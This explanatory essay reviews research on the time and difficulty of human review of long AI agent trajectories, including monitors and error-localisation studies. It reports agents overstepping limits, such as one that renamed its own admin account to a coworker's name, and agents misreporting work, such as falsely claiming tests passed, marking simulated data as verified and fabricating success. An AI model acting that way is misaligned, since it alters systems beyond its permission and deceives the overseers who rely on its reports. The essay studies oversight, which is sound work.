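# The cost of rebuilding context when humans review long AI agent trajectories

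## What a reviewer must know to judge an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, opening web pages, editing files and sending messages. It chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones. Its trajectory is the ordered record of everything it does in one run, which can include hundreds of actions. People still judge much of this work, either by approving a risky action before it happens or by deciding afterwards whether to accept a result. The person judging, called the reviewer, has usually not watched the earlier actions, and so must first rebuild the context by learning the goal, what the agent has done and the current state of the task. The time this takes depends heavily on how much of the trajectory the reviewer needs to understand to make the judgement.

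### A run that ends in waiting

*The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces a simulated software firm for testing agents. The firm has its own code host, document store and chat, and language models play the agent's coworkers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines one released run from this firm in detail. The agent, which used Amazon's Nova Pro model, had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner over chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server.

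The agent was logged in to the chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page with its second browser action, and seven actions later it had changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner", so the directory listed two people with that name. It guessed one address for the repository and one for the wiki, and ran two web searches, but none of these worked. It then sent a direct message beginning "Hi Alex" to a different colleague, Mike Chen, asking for the address. After that, it answered all 81 prompts to continue by reporting that it was waiting for Alex Turner. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

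Suppose a reviewer opens the run around the sixtieth of those waiting messages. The reviewer sees an agent that has asked a colleague a question and had no answer, so the obvious responses are to let it wait or to nudge Alex. To see what is wrong, the reviewer needs the original instruction (which names the person to ask and gives no permission to edit the user directory), the renaming, the directory listing with its duplicate name, and the message to Mike Chen with its header. Without the header, the message would mislead the reviewer, because "Hi Alex" seems to confirm the agent's account.

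How many of these the reviewer needs depends on the decision. The message and its header are enough to decide whether waiting makes sense. To decide whether it is safe simply to stop the run, the reviewer also needs to know about the renamed account, because it stays renamed even if the run is stopped or the agent is restored to an earlier saved state.

The log contains 201 events, 98 of them actions by the agent. If the 81 waiting turns are among those 98, as the counts suggest, the agent did everything of substance in its first 17 actions, and a reviewer scrolling back from the end must pass 81 near-identical messages to reach them. Relying on a short summary instead is also risky. Xu and colleagues describe an agent that renamed another user, but in the released record the agent renamed itself. If they were describing this run, someone who relied on their one-line summary would try to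 repair the wrong account.

### Steps, transcripts and trace displays

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that assembles the model's input, carries out its tool calls and keeps track of the run. The harness gives the model the task and the record so far, the model produces an action, and the harness executes it and adds the result to the record. This cycle then repeats. A step is one action together with its result. Step counts from different projects are hard to compare because Xu and colleagues count calls to the model, while others count messages or logged events.

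Wang and colleagues write a trajectory as an alternating sequence

x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, o₂, …, x_T

where each *a* is an action, each *o* is the result the agent observed, and each *x* is the state of the agent and its surroundings. A transcript, the full written record of a trajectory, contains the actions and the observations along with the agent's messages. It contains the states only so far as some observation happened to reveal them. Anthropic, the AI company, draws the same line in its engineering guidance on testing agents. There the outcome is the final state of the environment, separate from the transcript: an agent may end by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

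Most users never open the transcript. They see a trace display, the often shortened view that an interface offers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined a display that lists the agent's steps with summaries in between, and participants missed small but consequential errors in it. A reviewer can therefore lack a fact either because the transcript never captured it or because the display left it out or made it hard to find.

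The timing of the review also matters. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes review during a run as a fixed sequence in which the software pauses the action, presents context to the reviewer, records the decision and resumes accordingly. The agent is idle while the person reads, so reading time delays the run. Research on automated cars measures a similar delay, called take-over time, from the request until the driver acts on the controls. After a run, nobody is waiting and the record is complete, but the effects have already happened. If the renaming had come up for approval, the reviewer would have had about nine actions to look at and could have kept the directory intact by refusing. After the run, the same person has 98 actions to search and an account to put right.

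*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues on similar grounds that people must assess agents while they run, because reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors and no test before release can cover every sequence of actions. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), however, talked most about checking outputs after the run. While agents worked, they glanced at the screen or relied on indirect cues such as an abnormally long run time. With the waiting agent, a developer would have known from the long run time that something was wrong, but would still have had to find out what it was.

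Keeping runs short is one way to avoid the problem. Pan and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, surveyed 86 deployed systems and found that 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. A reviewer has little context to rebuild after ten steps. Rebuilding context becomes a serious problem for the remaining systems, and for everyone who wants to give agents longer tasks.

### Situation awareness

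Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, describe what the overseer of a long run needs with a concept from human-factors research, situation awareness, which Mica Endsley set out in 1995. It has three levels, and each corresponds to a question about an agent's action:

- **Perception**, noticing what is there. What has the agent done, and what state are things in now? In the renamed-account run, the message header names Mike Chen and the directory lists two Alex Turners.
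- **Comprehension**, understanding what it means. How do these facts bear on the goal and on what the agent was free to do? Nobody has asked the real Alex Turner anything, and the agent has altered a shared directory that it had reason only to read.
- **Projection**, foreseeing what comes next. What follows if the agent carries on, and what follows if the reviewer stops it? Alex Turner will not reply to a question that went to somebody else, and the false name will outlast the run.

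The levels depend on one another. A reviewer who missed the header can reason well about how long to wait for Alex and still be wrong. A reviewer can also see what the agent did but miss what it means. In an example from Sun and colleagues, an agent drops incomplete records from a dataset. The deletion may be easy to notice, but its meaning depends on the research question, because the remaining records may represent a different population. The user would want to know about the choice even though it might be reasonable.

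Perception is the level that takes the most time when a person reviews an agent's work. A driver or pilot can get much of the present state from the windscreen and the instruments, but the state of an agent's work is scattered over messages, tool results and files, and an early action may matter more than anything now on the screen. When Wang and colleagues annotated 95 failed runs, they found that faults typically arose early.

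### Where the review time goes

Review time divides naturally into five parts, and run length does not affect them equally.

| Part | In the renamed-account run | What makes it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the goal | Read the instruction: ask Alex Turner, copy the repository, start the server | A long brief, or one that the user changed on the way |
| Finding the relevant steps | Locate the renaming and the message among 98 actions | The length of the run, unless something points to the steps |
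| Reading them | Two actions, one directory listing, one message header | The number and size of the relevant steps |
| Checking them against the world | Open the live user directory and the chat with Mike Chen | The number of claims and outside changes; poor access to the systems |
| Deciding | Stop the run, restore the account, ask the real Alex Turner | The stakes and the number of options |

As a rough model, for a run of *n* steps of which *k* are relevant, with *m* facts to check outside the transcript,

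T ≈ g + s·n + r·k + c·m + d

where *g* is the time to learn the goal, *s* the time to skim one step, *r* the time to read one properly, *c* the time per outside check and *d* the time to decide. Only the search term, s·n, must grow with the run, and it does so only for a reviewer who searches by skimming. Long runs often have larger *k* and *m* as well, but not always. Wang and colleagues point out that the renamed-account run is long in turns and minutes and yet made only two changes outside the agent, the account name and the misdirected message. A reviewer who could filter the log for outside changes would get two hits, and would get the same two if the agent had waited for 800 turns.

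Finding the relevant steps in a log can take a long time. The failed runs of web-search agents collected in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens, the word fragments that models process. That many tokens of ordinary English would be nearly 50,000 words and take more than three hours to read. To avoid slow, unguided reading from end to end, *SearchAuditor* first used a language model to propose likely error regions. Such pointers save the reviewer most of the skimming, but they can be wrong. Filters also miss omissions, because the log has no entry for something the agent failed to do, such as looking for the real Alex Turner.

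Reading a step is different from checking its result in the world, as a second case from Wang and colleagues shows. HyperAgent, a system of several cooperating agents, was repairing a fault in the plotting library Matplotlib. One agent ran a test script that opened an interactive window, so the only printed output was a message about a font cache. The agent nevertheless reported that the issue was resolved, adding at the end that the output shown was "just an example". The planning agent thanked it for the results and closed the task as tested. A reviewer can learn from that step's raw output that no test was completed, but has to run the program and move its slider to learn whether the repair works. This check takes the same time after twenty steps as after two thousand, provided that the environment still exists. If somebody has reset it, the reviewer has only the transcript.

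It is still unclear how much the effort of rebuilding context affects the quality of review. Wang and colleagues note that although trace review is widespread, the effect of trace length on quality has not been measured.

### Judging one action, finding a fault, clearing a run

Reviewers do at least three different jobs with a transcript, and a time measured for one of them says little about the others.

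To judge one action, a reviewer starts from that action and works back to whatever supports or undermines it. The reviewer is looking for what Sun and colleagues call minimal sufficient evidence, the smallest set of passages that supports a finding about the agent's decision. The nearest published times come from annotation projects in which a model had already flagged possible errors. Human reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of fabricated information in industrial agent workflows, spent 8 to 12 minutes per trajectory with a file that gave the suspected error type and its predicted location. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators judged model-flagged errors with the full trajectory available, and took about 20 minutes per run for simulated customer service and 30 for data-analysis code. A run in *Counsel* could contain several flags, so judging a single action may well take less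 time. However, the reviewers in these projects worked after the fact with no agent waiting, and the flags had already narrowed their search.

When a run is known to have failed, the reviewer must find where it went wrong without being given a step to start from. To call a step the root of the failure, the reviewer must also rule out the steps before it. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) gave this job to 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science, with model-written summaries of activity to help them navigate. When two of them annotated the same run, they named exactly the same step in 40.3% of pairs and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Some of this disagreement must come from the question rather than from carelessness, since a failure can have several defensible roots. Whatever the cause, one reviewer's answer is weak evidence about the exact step, even if that reviewer took a long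 time.

Clearing a whole run takes the most work of these jobs because the reviewer must check every action, whereas one bad action is enough to condemn a run. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, *aₜ ∈ A* must hold for every *t*, where *A* is the set of actions that the task authorised. The reviewer therefore cannot stop early, and *k* equals *n* in the formula above. A correct result does not shorten the work much. *Annotrace* (2026), which presents a tool for annotating agents step by step, gives the example of a run that answers its question correctly and so counts as a success to anyone who grades runs as wholes, whatever happened in the steps between. Similarly, an agent that renamed a colleague's account and then got its server running would have passed a check on the server.

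*TRAIL* (2025) provides the best available estimate of how long this kind of reading takes. Its annotators went through every model call and tool call in sequence and recorded any errors. A first pass took 30 minutes on average for general research questions and 40 for software repairs. Four rounds of verification at about 20 minutes each brought the totals to roughly 110 and 120 minutes, and in the traces reported for those rounds the verifiers revised a little over 5% of the entries. Those traces averaged only about 21 calls for the research questions and 15 for the repairs. At the same pace per call, a first pass over a run of 300 calls would take between seven and fourteen hours. This extrapolation is crude, since a practised reader speeds up and many calls are trivial, but even a quarter of that time is more than most people will spend checking work they delegated to save time.

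## Failed agent runs traced back to the first error

When a full reading would take hours, reviewers tend to start from the result and read backwards. Whether that works depends on how far the error is from the end. Several projects have measured this distance in failed runs, and in most of those runs the error occurred well before the last few steps. The distance varies a lot with the kind of task, and some failures have no single starting point.

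### Two ways to date an error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a collection of 184 runs in which a team of agents with different roles failed to answer a real-world question. Three experts marked where each run went wrong. In 58 runs the team was Magentic-One, in which a lead agent called the orchestrator directs four others, including a web browser and a coder. The other 126 runs came from teams that a program called CaptainAgent puts together for each question.

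The experts looked for what Zhang and colleagues call the decisive error. Take a failed run τ, replace the action at step *t* with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps follow correctly. If the altered run τ⁽ᵗ⁾ would succeed, the error at *t* was decisive. Where a run has several such errors, the label goes to the earliest:

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

Here *Z* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. The experts took 84 hours in total to find this step, or about 27 minutes per run, although the runs average only 22 steps by the count in *LongRCA Bench*. They spent some of that time opening the websites an agent had visited, to tell whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. They still marked between 15 and 30% of their labels as uncertain and had to settle those by discussion.

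Wang and colleagues, who also documented the renamed-account run, used this collection to study a slightly different question. They looked for the origin of each failure, the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure. A wrong assumption in a plan can be the origin even if a later step could still have avoided acting on it. They studied 95 failed runs, 88 from Who&When and seven from MAD, a collection of logs from several multi-agent systems.

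Wang and colleagues' annotation protocol is a four-page document with 38 fields for each run. The fields include the error's origin, where later work reused the error, the symptom, any evidence that contradicted the error before the symptom appeared, and what the agents did about it. Each field that names a step had to point to a specific place in the transcript so that others could check it. A trial on 20 runs found 14 places where the vocabulary did not fit, and Wang and colleagues revised the protocol accordingly. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each one from start to finish. It did not use the human labels, which Wang and colleagues kept for comparison.

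### What the 95 runs contained

In the Who&When runs, the median origin was 18% of the way through the run. The protocol places the symptom where the agents present the failing output as final, or where the run ends. The median gap from origin to symptom was 67% of the run's length. In steps, the median gap was only 5.5, but the mean was 17.9 and the longest was 126. The gap measures how much of the run passed before the error appeared in the result, and a careful reader might have noticed the error much sooner.

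The origin matched the human label in 40 of the 88 runs. In 37 it came earlier, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the labelled step acted on it. The extra steps are quick to read, and a reviewer who stops at the labelled step may correct one action but leave in place the plan that produced it. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent to its state just before the origin would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, and the agent would have repeated it.

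In the remaining 11 runs, the failure originated later than the human label indicated. Most of these labels marked a real error that the agents later fixed, while a different error remained uncorrected at the end of the run.

A reviewer could often have caught the error from the transcript alone by finding the right passage. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), an observation or message contradicted the error before the symptom appeared. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

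These results need some caution because a model produced them, and Wang and colleagues have no figure for how well people would agree with it. The model placed the origin of the failure within one step of the human label in 66% of the CaptainAgent runs but only 45% of the longer Magentic-One runs, which are most like the runs that reviewers struggle with. The two kinds of label should not always match, so some of the disagreement is not model error. Still, models cannot yet find the first error reliably. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models to find the first mistake in runs that people had labelled. The best found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs.

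Higher scores on other benchmarks may be weak evidence that a model can trace an error. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined a benchmark with deliberately planted errors. For two of its agent systems, a simple word-based classifier given one step at a time identified the planted step in 95 to 100% of runs. A judge could therefore do well on those runs without comparing steps. Wang and colleagues studied failures that arose naturally, which avoids this problem.

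The sample also leans towards runs that a person could read in full. Wang and colleagues dropped seven transcripts longer than 200,000 characters. Among the runs they kept from Who&When, the median length was 33 steps for Magentic-One and nine for CaptainAgent, which supplied 59 of the 88 runs. In a nine-step run, the point 0.18 of the way through falls in the second step. The CaptainAgent teams also ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current agents may go wrong at different points.

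### Reading the last 20 steps of 100

Even so, if the medians hold for a run of 100 steps, the error enters at about step 18 and the symptom appears some 67 steps later, at about step 85. (Medians do not add up exactly, but this is close enough for an illustration.) A reviewer who reads only steps 81 to 100 sees the failing result but misses the error and the first 60 or so steps after it.

This reviewer may also miss the evidence that contradicts the error. In 32 of the 95 runs, that evidence was already in the transcript when the error first appeared, which in the example means by step 18. The last 20 steps can also be falsely reassuring. The agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by replanning or trying again, but no response fully removed the error. A typical replan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

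Sometimes the final answer is misleading. In 25 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the orchestrator, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A reviewer who started from one of those answers would find no reasoning behind it. Wang and colleagues found these runs with a text search, so the count does not depend on the model's annotation. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25 runs.

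The distance from an error's origin to its symptom may not grow in proportion to the length of the run, though. For Magentic-One, the median distance was 18 steps. If the median stayed the same in longer runs, the last 20 steps would contain the error about half the time, and reading from the end would be a fairly good strategy.

Longer runs suggest that reading only the final steps is not enough to find the root error. *LongRCA Bench* contains 1,140 failed runs with a median length of 145 steps. The root error, meaning the earliest decisive error still unrepaired when the run ended, occurred a median of 48 steps before the end. A reviewer who read only the last 20 steps would therefore miss it in more than half of the runs. In 28.4% of the runs, more than 100 steps followed the root error, so reading the last 100 would miss it too.

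These errors are far from the end, but they are not especially early. In a run of 145 steps, 48 steps before the end is about two-thirds of the way through. The type of task may explain much of the difference from Who&When. More than half of the runs in *LongRCA Bench* are travel-planning tasks, and an agent is unlikely to make a mistake about lodging before it starts planning the lodging. In one such run, an agent treated nightly prices as totals for two nights, starting at step 73. A later check corrected an arithmetic error in the budget for food and activities but left the lodging total unchanged. A reviewer who saw only that check might reasonably have trusted the budget more, because the agents had caught a mistake.

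The final step on its own is even less informative. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs in which people had marked the first mistake, and in 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs the last step looked correct. When a late step looks wrong, it is often a consequence of an earlier mistake. In software runs, the chance of a wrong step was 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one, so a reviewer who finds a bad command near the end has good reason to keep checking earlier steps.

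Reading a run backwards does not always lead to a single step. Rahman and colleagues found no turning point in about 43% of the runs that failed their task. Those failures built up gradually, and a reviewer who insists on naming one origin may pick the most noticeable of several problems.

### Early errors and late signs in coding runs

Wang and colleagues cite *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs, as evidence that first errors come early and symptoms late. The study is stronger evidence than Wang and colleagues' own on one point, because people checked every label. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, then two people independently reviewed each complete failed run and settled the final labels. They agreed closely with each other, but the draft may have influenced them. The timing results come from the 1,184 failed runs and concern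 the decisive error, which is not necessarily the first one.

Zhao and colleagues marked three points in each failed run: the decisive error, lock-in (after which the agent never got back on course) and the first observable sign of failure. In half of the failed runs, the decisive error had occurred by step 7, lock-in by about step 12 and the first observable sign by about step 16. The median failed run had 27 steps.

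Lock-in usually comes soon after the error. The median gap within a run was one step, although the two medians above differ by five. (The difference between two medians need not equal the median difference.) The gap varied widely, and in 239 runs the agent had more than ten steps in which it could still have recovered. Lock-in describes only what happened in these runs, since nobody tested whether a person could have rescued them later.

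In one run, an agent had to move into a code repository and build a website there. At step 2, its command to change directory failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong directory. It wrote every page there and saw no error message until step 23, when Git, the version-control program, reported that the directory was not a repository. To someone who reads only the end, this looks like a problem with saving the work, but the cause is the failed directory change 21 steps earlier.

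Agents' behavior after lock-in makes the end of a transcript harder to interpret. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent mainly spent its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, for a median of 21 steps. The last 20 steps of such a run could all be sensible-looking repairs to something that didn't cause the failure. In 26% of failed runs, the agent fabricated success, generally at or after lock-in. Reviewers should be especially wary of late claims of success and should check them outside the transcript.

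An early error may not have caused the failure, since agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs. The reviewer has to go back to the error and then read forward to see whether it was corrected. This check can be short, because successful recoveries took a median of five steps.

### Judging an action before and after its consequences

A person who approves actions during a run has no later steps to consult, and evidence counts from Wang and colleagues suggest how much this limits them. The transcript already contradicted the error when it entered in 32 of 95 runs, and that number had risen to 68 by the time the symptom appeared. Even a perfect reader using only the transcript could therefore have objected at the moment of the error in only about a third of the runs.

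In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of later information by having models judge the same action several times. They used 2,849 actions from 167 trajectories in ALFWorld, a text-based game in which an agent does household tasks. The judge scored each action from 0 to 1 for whether it had contributed usefully to the goal. The judge first saw only the history up to and including the action, then also the action's immediate result, and then 25%, 50%, 75% and finally all of the rest of the run.

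They ranked the actions in each run by score and measured how far each one moved from its place in the history-only ranking. For JEV, a commercial model built to return choices and scores instead of text, the average move was 1.95 places when it was given the immediate result and 3.30 when it was given the whole run. The runs averaged about 17 actions, so these shifts are substantial.

In one run the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug there cold, took it out, heated it in the microwave and put it back. JEV scored two of these actions as follows.

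| What the judge saw | Putting the cold mug in the cabinet | Opening the microwave |
|---|---|---|
| History only | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Immediate result added | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 25% of what followed | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 50% of what followed | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 75% of what followed | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Whole run | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Including the immediate result made both judgements worse. Placing the mug looked like progress because the command had worked, while opening the microwave did not yet look useful. JEV gave opening the microwave proper credit only when its input included the heating. Even with the whole run as input, it gave 0.60 to a placement that the agent had to undo.

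A separate comparison suggests that the later judgement is often more accurate, which a change in ranking alone does not show. Liu and colleagues examined successful runs from situations where the agent could either do the necessary first job, such as heating, or skip to the easier one. JEV's average score for the first action from that point rose from 0.41 with the history alone to 0.59 with the whole run, and the other five models tested also gave higher scores with the whole run.

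JEV's scores also depend on the question it is asked. When it saw the whole run and was asked whether the task would succeed after each action, it scored actions that completed part of the task only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing. The gap was 0.36 when it was asked whether each action helped. People reviewing a finished run would probably also do better to ask what each action contributed, since the outcome is the same for every action.

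It is unclear how much of this applies to people. The judges were models, and the runs had at most 30 actions in a simple game. A person knows without hindsight that the mug has to be heated first. On unfamiliar technical work, where consequences are harder to foresee, hindsight might matter to a reviewer at least as much as it did to the models. Liu and colleagues conclude that models of this kind are better suited to scoring actions after a run than to filtering them live.

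Zhao and colleagues found a similar result with coding agents. They gave a monitor, a model that reads the transcript and flags problems, only the first part of each run and asked whether the run had already locked in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the cases. Adding the task's core requirements raised the catch rate to 28.8%. The rate rose most, from 3% to 22%, where the agent had ignored a requirement. Even then, the monitor rarely gave a warning before lock-in.

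For live review, this suggests putting the task's requirements next to the proposed action and checking what the action assumes. Unverified assumptions were the most common cause of decisive errors in the coding runs, at 30.7%, and some can be checked very quickly. In the website run, one command to print the current directory would have exposed the error at step 2, while reading more of the transcript at that point would not have.

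A later reviewer can start from the consequences and work back, but should judge separately whether the action led to the failure and whether it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time. Rahman and colleagues had their annotators apply the second standard, and *LongRCA Bench* notes that a root error need not be recognisable when it occurs. A later review may find that an approved action caused the failure, but that does not show that the person who approved it could have known it would.

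## How much of a long record one judgement needs

A reviewer who already knows which decision is in doubt may need to read very little of the transcript to judge it. AgentMonBench, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, links decisions by coding agents to the passages that prove them. It has three parts of 100 examples each. In two of them, SpecGAP and SilentSwap, a monitor compares a task document with finished code. The third, FeedbackTrace, is closer to reviewing a trajectory because it uses records of real coding sessions. These average about 54,000 tokens, and each contains one decision that the user later objected to.

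### From a user's objection to a labelled decision

The sessions come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to log their work with coding agents in public repositories. These developers are early adopters of a new tool. Some of the worst sessions are probably missing, because a log never reaches the collection if the user throws away everything the agent produced. A user's message counts as pushback if it corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports that the result is broken.

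Sun and colleagues looked for Python sessions in which the pushback responded to a consequential decision by the agent. In one example, the agent's way of cleaning up a session risked deleting saved data the user wanted to keep. The annotators used the pushback to decide where to look, but they could not cite it as evidence, and the monitors never saw it.

A language model drafted a label for each session and people corrected it. The label starts with three short sentences stating what the agent decided, what effect this had, and what the user should confirm. It then gives the minimal sufficient evidence, a set of passages that together must support every factual claim in the label. Each passage is either one paragraph of an agent's response or one tool call with its result, and removing any one must leave some claim unsupported.

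The last part of the label is the decision's criticality. Annotators marked a decision "must disclose" if it broke an explicit constraint, changed the meaning of the task, risked substantial rework or would probably have changed the user's choice. They marked it "worth disclosing" if it was less risky and easier to reverse but still affected things like cost or maintainability.

Two people independently reviewed all 100 sessions and agreed on 93. But both could see the user's objection, a hint that a reviewer opening a fresh session doesn't have. Choosing the passages also took some judgement, since the final evidence differs from the model's draft in 36 sessions and the criticality differs in 25.

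### One or two passages, by rule

Every decision in FeedbackTrace has one or two passages of evidence. This understates what a reviewer needs, because the annotators were instructed to narrow or rewrite any finding that needed a third. They also kept only decisions they could prove from the part of the session that runs from the user's most recent request up to the objection. A decision that made sense only alongside something the agent did before that request would have been excluded.

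The user's messages do not count as evidence either, so a reviewer judging the cleanup decision has to read at least one message that the label does not list to learn that the user wanted the data kept. The reviewer also has to know that the user did not later approve the deletion. Two passages are not enough to establish that, and Sun and colleagues told their monitors to check the complete record for any such approval.

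In the renamed-account run, the full explanation of why the agent waited for nothing depends on three passages besides the original instruction. The FeedbackTrace rules would have required an annotator to reduce it to a smaller finding, such as "the agent renamed its own account". That finding is true and easy to prove, but it does not explain why the run got stuck.

The 100 sessions show that a very small part of a long record can be enough to prove a consequential fault, but not how often this happens.

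### Three hours or a few minutes

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute on average. Most fall between 175 and 300. By the usual rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of an English word, 54,000 tokens are roughly 40,000 words, and

40,000 ÷ 238 ≈ 168 minutes,

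or nearly three hours. A fast reader would need about two and a quarter hours and a slow one almost four.

Reading two passages takes little more than a minute if they are 150-word paragraphs and about eight minutes if they are 1,000-word tool results. These lengths are guesses, chosen to give a plausible range. FeedbackTrace sessions also vary widely in length, and Sun and colleagues split them into thirds by token count.

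| What the reviewer reads | Approximate words | Time at 238 words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Two short paragraphs | 300 | 1 minute |
| Two long tool results | 2,000 | 8 minutes |
| Median session, shortest third | 7,100 | 30 minutes |
| Median session, middle third | 21,700 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Average session | 40,000 | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| Median session, longest third | 64,600 | 4 hours 30 minutes |
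| Longest session | 245,000 | 17 hours |

A few very long sessions raise the average, but a typical session still takes about an hour and a half to read, at least ten times as long as two passages take.

All of these times are for reading prose, but much of the record is code and logs. File paths and program symbols break into many tokens, so the true word count is probably lower, and some of the tokens may be formatting that a person would never look at. But unfamiliar code usually takes longer to understand than the same number of words in an article. A reviewer could take longer than estimated on a dense 20-line function but make up the time on 2,000 lines of installation messages.

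Reviewers would scan some of those messages instead of reading them all at 238 words per minute. Brysbaert describes an older scheme by the reading researcher Carver that puts scanning for particular words at 650 words per minute. Scanning the average session at that speed takes about an hour. But scanning works only if reviewers know what to look for. They can find a deletion by searching for the command, but an unstated assumption may leave no words to search for.

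Sun and colleagues did not time any human reviewers, so the table is only arithmetic. *Beyond Final Answers* reports 8 to 12 minutes per trajectory. Those times come from different runs and a different task, but they suggest that a reviewer with a good pointer still spends several minutes checking whether it is right.

### Locating the passages in longer sessions

The saving depends on something finding the right passages first. Sun and colleagues tested eight language models as monitors. They gave each model the whole session up to the objection, told it that the session contained a decision the user should confirm, and asked it to describe the decision and cite one or two passages. With the plain chronological record, the best models cited at least one passage from the reference evidence in 55 of the 100 sessions.

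For three of the models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3), Sun and colleagues broke the results down by session length. The average hit rate fell from 0.667 in the shortest third of sessions (at most about 17,000 tokens) to 0.422 in the longest third (at least 47,500 tokens). So the monitors were least reliable on the sessions where a pointer would save a person the most reading.

This comparison is between different sessions, rather than padded and unpadded versions of the same session, so the long ones may contain harder decisions. Still, the reference evidence always came after the user's most recent request. The earlier history contained none of the passages the monitor had to cite, though it may have been useful for interpreting them.

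The strict hit rule does not explain most of the misses. Under that rule, a monitor might miss by citing a different passage that proves the same point, but Sun and colleagues also had two judge models score the evidence and give credit for equivalent proof. By that measure, the same three monitors averaged between 0.46 and 0.55 over all sessions, about the same as their hit rates.

When the monitors failed, they usually had the evidence they needed but misjudged it. Sun and colleagues examined the sessions in which these three models had failed to identify or fully explain the decision (between 55 and 66 per model, depending on the judge). The reference passages were in the model's input every time. A test that supplies the whole history nearly guarantees this, but it still means that a larger input window would not have fixed these failures. Similarly, the agents in Wang and colleagues'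 failed runs often had the contradicting evidence in their input and never mentioned it.

### Grouping the record by request

Sun and colleagues tried to make the evidence easier to find by reorganising the record into what they call an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. For a session, an ordinary program builds it in five steps, without a language model:

1. It splits the record into the same passages that the annotators could cite, and gives each one an identifier and a position.
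2. It groups passages into behaviours. A behaviour has three parts: what the user demanded, what the agent did about it and what the agent reported back. The program matches them through explicit links in the log, such as the identifiers that connect a tool call to its result.
3. It groups behaviours that belong to the same task into a scope.
4. It links the scopes. One kind of link joins consecutive tasks, and another joins a task to an earlier one that it explicitly cites.
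5. It lays out the original text scope by scope, in the original order within each. It labels the scope with the latest activity "current" and all others "history".

The graph is G = (E, B, S, R), where E is evidence, B is behaviours, S is scopes and R is relations. The monitor then reads the layout and makes the judgement.

In the cleanup example, this arrangement would put the user's demand, the deletion and the agent's report side by side, even if work on another task separated them in the log. This would make a mismatch between the demand and the action easier to notice.

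The graph raised the hit rate of all eight models, by 3 to 12 percentage points and about 6 on average. Claude Sonnet 5 gained the most, from 48% to 60%, and the best models reached 61%. In the longest third of sessions, the average hit rate of the three models in the length analysis rose by 10.8 points, to about 53%. The effect was less consistent in shorter sessions. In each of the two shorter thirds, the graph lowered the hit rate of one of the three models. With only 33 or 34 sessions per group, a small change for one model could easily be noise.

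Removing the grouping into behaviours from the graph, while keeping the scopes and links, lowered the scores of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 by 12 points each. Both then scored 6 points lower than they had with the plain chronological log. Partly reorganising a record can apparently make it harder to use than leaving it alone, at least for a model.

It is unclear how much the graph would help a person. The graph keeps nearly all of the original text, so reading the whole layout saves no time. A summary is shorter but can introduce errors of its own. A person might save time by reading the current scope and skipping most of the history, and the behaviours might make that safer, but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

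They did give the graph to a working agent, OpenAI's Codex, along with other review tools. Codex attempted five research tasks once with the tools and once without, and it disclosed the key problem only when it had them. In one task, an agent's connection to an outside service passed all four of its checks, but the operation record contained no live requests because the program had reused a stored response. That one record was enough to correct the claim that the connection worked. But the tools also included checklists and automatic prompts to start a review, so these five pairs of runs do not isolate the graph's contribution.

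### One proven fault and the rest of the run

A couple of passages can prove that one of the agent's decisions was wrong. To show that the run has no other faults, a reviewer has to check every action, which requires the entire record. The reviewer can read less only by ruling out whole classes of steps. For example, if the only question is whether the agent changed something it shouldn't have, the reviewer can skip commands that only read files.

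When building FeedbackTrace, Sun and colleagues checked each full session for other decisions that met their criteria and discarded the session if they found one. Having only one fault to find per session makes scoring simpler, but ordinary sessions are often messier. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. Sessions in their collection average about 13 prompts, which would mean around six objections per session.

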